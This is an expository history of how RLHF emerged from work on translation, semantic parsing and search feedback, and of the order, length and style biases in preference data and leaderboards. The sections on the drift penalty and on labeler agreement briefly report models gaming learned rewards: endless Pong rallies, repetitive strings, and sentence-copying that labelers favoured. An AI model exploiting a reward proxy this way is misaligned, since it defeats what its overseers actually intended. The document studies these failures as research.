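Normalising removes differences in how strict raters are by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings and dividing by their standard deviation. If a harsh rater averages 2 and a generous one averages 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, then a 3 from the first and a 5 from the second both become +1. Pairwise choices don't need this correction.

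Before any filtering, ratings and pairwise choices were about equally reliable. Students agreed with themselves somewhat more often when comparing pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing pairs slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating, on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those giving ratings had trouble weighing different kinds of error, especially in long sentences with one serious mistake, while those comparing pairs struggled when the two translations were nearly alike or equally bad.

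The filtered figures are hard to compare, though they seem to favour ratings, at 0.51 against 0.39. The researchers kept only raters whose agreement with themselves was above 0.49 for ratings and above 0.66 for pairs, which left eight people in one group and five in the other. With groups this small, the result depends heavily on a few individuals.

### From 800 translations to a better system

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the ratings and another, with the Bradley-Terry formula, to predict the pairwise choices. Each reward model then scored new translations while reinforcement learning adjusted a German-to-English system that had not been trained on TED talks. For comparison, they repeated both procedures with automatic scores in place of the students' judgments.

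| Training | BLEU, human judgments | BLEU, simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Directly on the logged ratings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model from pairwise choices | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model from ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Reward model from ratings by the 8 most consistent raters | 28.1 | – |

Student judgments of 800 translations led to a gain of 1.1 points, whereas 148,000 ratings at eBay produced no improvement. Reference translations for all the training talks would have added about 7 points. The reward models helped because they could score any number of new translations, while training directly on the log was limited to the 800 that the students had judged.

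The researchers attributed the success to reliable feedback. The comparison with eBay supports this, but the two studies also differed in language, material and method. Within the study, keeping only the eight most consistent raters raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51 but left BLEU unchanged, which counts against their explanation. However, averaging ratings from fewer people may have cancelled some of the benefit.

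The advantage of ratings over pairs is also uncertain. Repeated training runs gave very similar scores, so chance in training probably does not explain the gap, but a different group of students might have produced a different result. The gap was just as large with simulated judgments, which contain no human inconsistency, so unreliable choices cannot fully explain it. The simulated preferences were weak because the calculation turned scores of 0.6 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, into a preference of only 57% to 43%.

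Human judgments also made up a small part of the reward models' training. To prevent overfitting, the researchers added 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which supplied about four in five training batches. They did not test a reward model trained on the added data alone, so the study has no equivalent of eBay's control, and it is unknown how much of the 1.1 points came from the students' judgments. The half-point gain from training directly on the log raises the same doubt as at eBay, because half of the logged translations came from a system already adapted to the talks.

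The results are evidence against the assumption that comparisons must be more consistent than ratings. The students agreed no more when comparing translations than when rating them, even though the chosen pairs differed unusually widely in quality, which should have made comparing easy. The results do not establish that ratings are better than pairwise choices for training translation systems, let alone chatbots.

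### Asking about parts of an output

A rating for a whole sentence does not show which words were wrong. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) asked users about the parts of an output separately. Their semantic parser turns English questions into queries for the geographical database OpenStreetMap. A user who asks how many hotels there are in Paris cannot easily judge whether the answer, 951, is right, and few users could check the query, which is in a specialised computer language.

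The researchers converted each query into simple statements, such as "the town is Paris" and "the user is looking for hotels." Users marked each statement right or wrong, and a program assigned each answer to the matching part of the query. Nine people checked 995 queries, taking an average of 16.4 seconds per query, and fully approved 531 of them.

Lawrence and Riezler also found a way to use normalisation with neural networks, which had remained an open problem in 2017. They recalculated the total probability of the logged outputs only a few times per pass through the log and used the slightly outdated value between recalculations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of questions answered correctly with the share of answers that were correct.

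| Training | 995 queries, human feedback | 22,765 queries, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating only completely correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| One reward per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One reward per query, normalised | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| A reward for each part | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| A reward for each part, normalised | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, the best method gained one point and significantly outperformed both the starting system and imitation of the approved queries. This result is cleaner than eBay's in that the log came from the parser the researchers were trying to improve, so there was no better system to copy. Most of the corrected errors involved the database's labels. For example, the parser had looked for florists under a general label for retail areas and learned to use the label for florists.

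The simulated results suggest that much more feedback would help, but the simulated answers had none of the mistakes that human answers would contain. The experiment had only one judgment per query, so it could not measure how often people disagreed.

### Correcting errors or just marking them

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking the wrong words in a translation with correcting it in full. Ten native German speakers, most of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on English-to-German translations of TED talks. Each person marked errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

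The same system also looked worse when people corrected its translations than when they marked errors. People left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, and they changed more than twice as many words as they would have marked. Some of the changes were unnecessary. One person replaced a good "es war" ("it was") with "es handelte sich um", a more formal phrase with much the same meaning. Because the correction task itself introduces this bias, an engineer who measured quality by the number of corrected words would conclude that the system was much worse than the markings suggested.

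Correction missed some errors too. The system had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the error survived in the corrected text. Markings also could not show a missing word or a wrong word order.

Kreutzer and colleagues trained on the markings by giving each word a weight δ_t of 0.5 if it was unmarked and −0.5 if it was marked, and then maximising

Σ_t δ_t log π(y_t | y_<t, x).

This makes unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely. In the comparisons below, a whole-sentence judgment gives every word in the sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked.

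| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| Corrections | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections, for about the same effort as marking | 24.1 |
| Error markings | 24.6 |
| Random markings | 24.1 |
| Whole-sentence judgments from the markings | 24.5 |

Markings matched corrections at a fraction of the effort. The random markings were a control, like the shuffled stars, and here the real feedback did better by half a point. Three bilingual raters also compared the new translations with the old ones. When the system had been trained on markings, they preferred the new version in 43% of cases and the old one in 36%. When it had been trained on corrections, they preferred the new version in 49% and the old one in 35%.

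Judging whole sentences worked almost as well as marking the wrong words. Agreement between annotators was a poor guide to what the system could learn. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections, yet both led to the same BLEU score. A later pilot study, *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), put the markings into a language model's prompt, together with similar translations and their corrections, and found that the model could correct the marked errors.

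### A complaint about pairwise preferences

In their 2020 position paper *Learning from Human Feedback*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence drew on these studies to explain why companies mostly used their logs to evaluate systems rather than to train them. They started from a 2019 list of obstacles to reinforcement learning in practice, which concerned systems such as robots, and argued that it understated the difficulties of learning from people. They retitled the paper *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* in 2021.

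Some of the obstacles Kreutzer and colleagues list are familiar: live updates are risky, logs lack exploration, and bandit feedback is sparse. Others concern the judgments. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and a chatbot prompt has even more acceptable replies, so people can disagree without being careless. The design of the feedback screen also affects what the system learns, as the difference between marking and correcting translations had shown. Kreutzer and colleagues recommended studying the screens as well as the algorithms.

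They also objected to researchers' "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons. They wrote that researchers had promoted learning from pairwise preferences for summarisation, but that the reliability of the signal "has not been evaluated". They cited two of the papers that established RLHF, but the complaint is right about only one of them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) studied video games and simulated robots. It stated that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, but reported no agreement rate. Its reward model assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time.

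The complaint is wrong about *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which reported that the people hired to compare summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper that the complaint did not cite, also published agreement figures. Its labelers picked the best of four texts, and pairs of them made the same choice 38% of the time in one task and 46% in another, where guessing would give 25%.

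Subtracting the chance rate and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance puts these percentages on roughly the same scale as alpha. The 72% becomes (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44, and the other two become 0.17 and 0.28. By this rough measure, Stiennon and colleagues' trained labelers agreed more than the translation students had on pairs, even after filtering. The comparison somewhat favors the labelers, because their figures exclude cases in which a judge had no preference.

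A narrower version of the complaint is correct, because none of the three papers measured the reliability of people's ratings and comparisons on the same material, so none could show that comparisons were more reliable. Ziegler and colleagues did have practical reasons for giving up ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the system's output changed during training. Normalising with a fixed correction for each labeler can correct the differences between labelers but cannot remove the drift.

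The position paper also overstated its case by calling it "false" that comparing two translations is easier than rating one. It cited agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for pairs, but those figures come from eight and five raters, respectively, after filtering. The original study found agreement of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs before any adjustment, and described the two kinds of feedback as comparable.

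## What the first RLHF papers took from search and translation, 2017–2022

Paul Christiano co-wrote the four papers that took RLHF from video games to the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used it to train game-playing agents and simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), extended it to instructions of all kinds and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The table shows which earlier work each paper cites.

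| Earlier work | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joachims's click papers of 2002 and 2005 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weighting clicks by propensity | No | No | No | No |
| Simulated translation ratings, Nguyen and colleagues | Came later | Yes | Yes | No |
| Students' judgments of translations, Kreutzer and colleagues | Came later | Yes | No | No |
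| eBay shoppers' ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues | Came later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback on a semantic parser, Lawrence and Riezler | Came later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Early preference-based reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No | No |

Stiennon and colleagues give the strongest acknowledgement of search in their 2020 paper, writing that their reward modelling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank", the branch of search research that trains scoring functions on relevance judgments or clicks. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt just as Joachims's ranking function scored a page for a query, and both learn only from the difference between two scores.

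But the sentence is weak evidence that the method came from search. Christiano and colleagues had used the same formula three years earlier. They credited it to Bradley and Terry and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, and they cited no paper on ranking search results. The 2020 citation looks more like an acknowledgment that search researchers had the idea first. The only click papers that Stiennon and colleagues cite are those of 2002 and 2005, which treat clicks as comparisons but predate the use of click models and propensity weighting to correct them.

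The translation citations are brief too. Ziegler and colleagues give one sentence to the simulated raters of Nguyen and colleagues and part of another to the student study. The next two papers list translation among several fields in which researchers had used human feedback as a reward, and Ouyang and colleagues say that this work "influenced" the earlier RLHF papers on summarisation. For translation, both papers cite the eBay study and a 2016 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, although the 2016 paper used BLEU, an automatic score, as its reward and involved no human ratings. Neither RLHF paper mentions that eBay's star ratings had failed to improve the translation system.

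Ideas also passed from RLHF to translation. In their 2018 student study, Kreutzer and colleagues cited Christiano and colleagues as earlier work that learned a reward function from people. They pointed out that none of the work they reviewed on learning from human feedback had systematically studied how reliable the feedback was.

### Robots and games as the main line of descent

Christiano and colleagues say they followed the approach of Riad Akrour and colleagues, who in 2012 and 2014 asked people to compare whole runs of an agent, learned a reward function from the answers, and trained the agent to score well on it. These are the basic steps of RLHF, but Akrour's tasks were small, and the reward had to be a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues had used short clips instead of whole runs, but their judges were simulated.

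Another precursor is TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008. A person watches an agent and rewards or punishes it directly, and the agent learns to predict this feedback. Christiano and colleagues describe TAMER's tasks as much simpler than their own and say an agent can learn them relatively quickly.

The new contribution in 2017 was scale. People compared clips of one or two seconds, and each comparison took them three to five seconds. This produced about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments, for less than ten times the human effort. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots learned nearly as well as they did from the true reward.

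The three later papers cite Christiano and colleagues, who cite Akrour, Wilson and TAMER, but none of the three cites those earlier works directly. Since the later papers omit even RLHF's acknowledged predecessors, the missing citations to propensity weighting don't prove that nobody at OpenAI knew about it. Still, the two essential steps of RLHF, learning a reward from comparisons and then training against it, have a documented source outside search and translation.

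Some language researchers reached a similar method separately. In 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues published a system that learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries that works much like BLEU. Ziegler and colleagues describe Böhm's work as concurrent with their own.

### The penalty for drifting

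A reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. They solved this by continuing to ask for comparisons as the agent changed.

Ziegler and colleagues added a second safeguard, which became a standard part of RLHF. They trained the language model on the modified reward

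R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave an answer a probability of 1% and the new model gives it 50%, the logarithm is ln 50, or about 3.9. With β = 0.1, the answer loses 0.39 points. Averaged over the new model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

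The best policy under this reward has a simple form. The expected value of R equals

−β × (average of log [π(y | x) / (ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]),

and this is highest when π(y | x) is proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The penalty therefore makes the reward model adjust the starting probabilities instead of replacing them. Suppose the starting model translates the thunderstorm sentence with "heavy", "violent" or "severe", and the reward model gives "violent" 1 point and the others 0.

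| | "Heavy" | "Violent" | "Severe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 52% | 40% | 7% |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 31% | 65% | 4% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

A translation that the starting model would never produce stays at zero however high its score.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to write cheerful continuations of stories, using an automatic score as the reward, and it produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Stiennon and colleagues varied β and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first as the model moved away from its starting point, but they got worse with further training, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The eBay translation system had failed in a similar way two years earlier.

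Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to two papers by Natasha Jaques and co-authors. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started from a neural network that had learned to compose melodies from existing music. They wanted it to follow rules of music theory as well, but did not trust the rules to capture everything that makes a melody good. Their objective was to maximise

E[r]/c − KL(π, ρ),

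the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the divergence from the original network. Multiplying by c turns this into the objective of Ziegler and colleagues, with c in the place of β. The idea is older still. Jaques and colleagues took it from KL control, a branch of control theory that they trace to work by Emanuel Todorov and others from 2007 onwards. What they added was to use a trained neural network as the thing to stay close to. They also tested the method on generating drug-like molecules.

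Translation research influenced RLHF most clearly through *Sequence Tutor*. The paper criticises earlier systems, including translation systems with BLEU as the reward, because reinforcement learning overwrote what they had learned from data. Bahdanau co-authored the paper, and his own BLEU-trained system was among those it criticises. This influence came from translation work that used automatic scores, not users' ratings.

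In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used a KL penalty to train a chatbot from logged conversations. They collected conversations between people and more than 40 chatbots over several months, then trained a new chatbot on them without letting it try out replies on people during training. A model trained this way tends to overrate replies that are rare in the log, a problem Strehl and colleagues had found with advertisements. The penalty limited this by keeping the new chatbot close to replies that were probable under a pretrained model.

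Swaminathan and Joachims's penalty for uncertain policies has a similar effect, but it shrinks as the log grows, whereas β stays at the value the engineer sets. A fixed penalty suits a reward model whose errors include bias. RLHF's safeguard against trusting feedback too far from the outputs people judged came from control theory and work on chatbots, with no sign that it drew on work in search.

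### From users to hired labelers

Jaques and colleagues argued in the 2019 paper that asking people to rate a chatbot by pressing a button would not scale. They instead rewarded the chatbot for signs such as positive sentiment in people's replies and longer conversations. OpenAI's researchers adopted the penalty but paid people to give explicit judgments.

The cost of collecting human comparisons looked manageable from the start. In 2017, 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Summaries were much more expensive, since the 2020 data set of nearly 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours. But the company collecting them could control the process in ways that eBay could not. It chose what labelers saw, taught them what to look for and dismissed those who did badly.

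Hiring labelers also made exploration easier, because labelers are paid to read bad outputs as well as good ones, while eBay had a reason to show shoppers only its best translation. Ziegler and colleagues showed four outputs for each prompt, so that a labeler had to read the prompt only once. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, although pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by training on all the pairs from each prompt in one step.

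The reward model could score as many new answers as training required, so nobody had to reweight old feedback to suit a new policy, which is a good reason to leave out propensities.

Large pretrained models let researchers do more with each human judgment. In the student study, the reward model was a small network that learned mostly from automatic scores. Ziegler and colleagues began with a copy of GPT-2, which could already produce fluent English. They trained it to write more vivid or more cheerful prose with 5,000 comparisons, and using 20,000 gave no clear improvement.

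The InstructGPT prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, however, and the roughly 40 contractors who labeled the data had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong and that the labelers could not see where an answer would appear. The contractors were attentive, whereas an eBay shopper knew exactly what they were looking for but may have ignored the translation.

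### Why comparisons

The student study found ratings and pairwise choices about equally reliable, and the reward model trained on ratings led to slightly better translations. Ziegler and colleagues cited the study as an example of using human judgments as rewards but did not discuss these results. Stiennon and colleagues did not cite it, and supported their choice of comparisons with a 2019 paper on evaluating chatbots.

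The RLHF researchers had evidence of their own, some of it unrelated to human consistency. Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons and scores using feedback from a program instead of a person. For simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that a network had trouble predicting them. In Atari games, where they reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better. Because the program never contradicted itself, these results concern how easily a network learns from each kind of feedback.

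Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10. The ratings differed between labelers and drifted over time, and the researchers had trouble catching careless workers. If most texts deserve a 7 or an 8, someone who gives every text a 7 will look reasonably accurate. This is a problem for anyone who pays by the task and needs to know who is actually doing the work, but it hardly arose for researchers who had recruited 30 students.

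Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. still used ratings, on seven-point scales, to evaluate their finished models. Ouyang et al. also doubted that comparisons were the most efficient kind of feedback, and suggested having labelers edit answers or criticise them in writing. They called for more study of how instructions and screen design affect the data. The translation researchers had already recommended studying screen design in their position paper.

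### What labelers agreed on

Ziegler and colleagues reported how often two people picked the same text out of four. Their main text gives the agreement between authors and labelers as 38% for cheerful continuations and 46% for summaries, but an appendix table gives those figures for pairs of labelers, and 44% and 38% for an author and a labeler. The appendix is more detailed and probably right. The figures below are for summaries of Reddit posts, and the last column adjusts for chance as before.

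| | Options | Agreement | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, two authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2019, two labelers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2019, author and labeler | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2020, two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2020, researcher and labeler | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |

In 2019 the labelers agreed with each other more than with Ziegler and colleagues, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own and that their judgments were biased rather than just noisy. The trained model's behaviour is further evidence of this. It copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a sentence copied from the source is usually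 accurate. The researchers suspect that some labelers looked for copied text as a quick check.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising labelers much more closely. New labelers practised on shared examples, and the researchers immediately explained their own choices. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the weakest labelers.

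After the adjustment, researchers agreed with each other about as often in both years, so the task had probably not become much easier, and most of the labelers' improvement seems real. The 77% comes from the subset of comparisons that researchers had labeled most often. For the training data as a whole, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73%, or 0.46 after the adjustment, which is far above 0.17. But labelers score well on this measure by agreeing with the researchers, so it would not detect a preference that both groups shared.

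The 2020 paper also treated random disagreement much as the translation work had. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected only one label per comparison because they preferred more comparisons to more reliable ones. Leaving out the less reliable workers did not improve the reward model, just as keeping only the most consistent students had not improved the translations.

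InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. To check whether the model had merely learned its own contractors' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues recruited other labelers who had contributed no training data. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in it. This is good evidence against overfitting to individuals, but weaker evidence against biases common to such workers, since the new labelers came from the same agencies.

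### People and histories

None of the Heidelberg researchers co-wrote any of the four papers. When they published their position paper in 2020, Kreutzer was at Google Research in Montreal, Lawrence at NEC Laboratories Europe, and Riezler still at Heidelberg. Bahdanau had closer links with the RLHF researchers. He co-wrote *Sequence Tutor* and, with Jan Leike, a 2018 paper on learning rewards from instructions. Leike also co-wrote the 2017 paper and InstructGPT.

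OpenAI's three language model papers all used proximal policy optimisation, a more elaborate method related to REINFORCE, Heidelberg's training rule. In 2024 *Back to Basics*, which Kreutzer co-wrote, argued for returning to REINFORCE in RLHF.

The 2022 InstructGPT paper gives a short history that begins with robots and Atari games, moves on to summarization, and then names dialogue, translation and semantic parsing as influences. Lambert's 2025 history keeps the robots and games but leaves out translation and search. Lambert's account matches the evidence on where the central method came from, but it omits an influence that OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged, though they never specified what they had borrowed.

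## Bias and noise in preference data, 2020–2026

Testing InstructGPT on new labelers could not reveal tastes that all the labelers shared. Search engineers modelled how shared habits, such as reading from the top, affect clicks, and corrected for the effect. People who collect preferences for a language model have simpler options, because they decide what the judge sees. They can shuffle the answers and discard labels that look unreliable. Published training methods rely mostly on those two steps. Explicit models of how judgments go wrong are more common on the public leaderboards that rank finished language models.

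### The order of two answers

The order in which answers appear seems to have a small effect on people's choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia data set in which three to five annotators compared each pair of answers. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The annotators may have favoured what they read last, or stronger models may have happened to supply more of the second answers. When the annotators rated helpfulness separately, the second answer also scored higher more often (39.3% against 33.9%), which fits either explanation. Swapping the answers for some annotators, as Microsoft's researchers did with search results, would have shown which explanation was right.

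Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary conversations into such contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in the resulting votes. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The changelog gives no size for either bias, but each now has its own term in the Bradley-Terry formula. With b for the left-hand advantage, the formula becomes

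P(left beats right) = σ(β_left − β_right + b),

where β is a model's strength and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Language models often replace people as judges, and the order in which they see the answers affects their choices by different amounts and even in different directions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that model judges favoured the second answer, agreeing with people 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), model judges ranked five answers at a time, and position changed an answer's chance of coming top only slightly, from 17.9% to 22.4%. An engineer therefore can't measure the effect in one judge and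 apply the correction to another.

The usual remedy is to randomise the order. Suppose that coming first adds 1 point to an answer's score, which is a strong effect.

| | A wins when shown first | A wins when shown second | Average | Without any order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally good | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| A better by 1 point | 88% | 50% | 69% | 73% |

When the order of the answers is randomised, equal answers still tie on average and the better answer still wins, though its lead appears slightly smaller than it is. Position still affects individual labels. Given two equal answers, the judge picks the first one 73 times in 100, and a reward model that isn't given the order treats each of those choices as a real preference. Over thousands of pairs, these errors favour no particular kind of answer, so randomising turns the bias into noise, and engineers need more labels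 to compensate.

Judging each pair in both orders removes more of the effect. This is easy with model judges, and Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues did it for every comparison in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). A human judge would have to read everything twice and might remember the first verdict. *DIAL* (2026) is closer to the methods used in search. It estimates the order effects of several model judges, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the corrected verdicts with people's preferences.

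### Length and style

Shuffling the order of answers does not remove a preference for longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), but their models still learned to write longer summaries. For the larger model, length explained about a third of the gap between training on feedback and ordinary supervised training. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before. This adjustment was part of the evaluation, not the training. The reward model's loss has no term for length, so training continued to reward whatever labelers liked about longer summaries.

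Chatbot Arena put a similar adjustment into its ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site, extends the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The four z's measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each starts as (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), where f is the length or the count, and LMSYS then normalises it. Before normalising, 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. A logistic regression finds the model strengths β and the style effects γ together, by minimising

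−(1/n) Σ log P(vote i), summed over all n votes.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of γ = 0.249. In an otherwise even contest, an answer longer by one normalised unit would win 56% of the time. The next largest coefficient, for lists, was 0.031. It rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length. With the full correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

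*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the analysis. Cheerful answers did slightly better than neutral ones, emoji made almost no difference, and length still had the largest effect. Style effects also depend on the setting. In August 2025, Arena switched its new search leaderboard to ratings without style correction after noticing that style affected search votes differently.

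This regression has the same form as the two-tower click model, which adds a number for the rank to a number for the document. In both cases the engineer estimates the effect of the unwanted variable, rank or length, and sorts by what is left. Microsoft could move a web page from rank 1 to rank 2 without changing the page or its relevance, but nobody can double the length of an answer without changing the answer, and length can be part of what makes an answer good.

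Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are longer by one unit. The regression attributes 0.25 of the gap to length and leaves 0.16, equivalent to winning 54% of votes. This correction is fair if A pads its answers, but if they are longer because they include the steps that make them correct, it removes some of the credit for their quality. The votes could be the same in both cases. Click models have a similar ambiguity between users who don't look at low results and users who don't trust them, but it doesn't change the ranking.

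LMSYS acknowledges the problem, citing step-by-step reasoning as an example, and says it wants to run randomised trials. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu et al. (2025) found that longer answers sway model judges because they contain more information. Instead of using regression, they compare answers of similar length.

LMSYS had a precedent in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that using regression to correct for length made the benchmark's results agree better with Chatbot Arena's and made its scores harder to raise with longer answers. The Arena's ratings were not corrected for length at the time, so AlpacaEval's judge presumably favored long answers even more than the Arena's voters did.

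Some researchers have moved the correction for length into training. Park and colleagues did this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), for a method that trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Nvidia's annotators rated verbosity separately from helpfulness, which lets a reward model predict each rating separately. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, a model trained on all five of Nvidia's ratings scored 92.4, slightly below the 93.0 scored by one trained on helpfulness alone, though the test does not isolate length bias.

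Correcting for length alone would leave other biases in place. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models also favour lists, links, bold text and emoji, and that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data can introduce a significant bias. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that model judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety.

### Who votes, and on which models

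Chatbot Arena uses inverse propensity scoring for one kind of selection. It picks pairs of models at random but favours pairs whose result is still uncertain, so it knows the probability P_t(a) of showing pair a at vote t. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, estimate how often one model of the pair beats the other as

(1/T) Σ H_t / P_t(a), summed over the votes on pair a,

where H_t is 1 if that model won and T is the total number of votes on all pairs. They weight the Bradley-Terry loss in the same way. Say a model wins 70% of 900 contests against one rival and 40% of 100 against another. Its raw win rate is 67%, but with both rivals counted equally it is 55%. In July 2025 Arena introduced a new version of these weights, and its margins of error widened, the usual cost of this kind of correction.

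The weights require the probability that a particular person visits Arena or types a particular prompt, which nobody knows, so Arena can only filter its data. It removes users whose votes look statistically abnormal, limits repeated prompts, and discards conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name. This catches careless and dishonest voters, but it doesn't make the remaining ones representative. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Modest changes to the data may also change the rankings, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found.

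The choice of models on Chatbot Arena caused a public dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million contests and found that companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, which is also why Swaminathan and Joachims penalised uncertain policies. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, publishing only the best score produced a gain of about 100 points, on a scale where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

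In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company then running the site, objects that the result of the paper's simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of variance. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes shrink that gain further.

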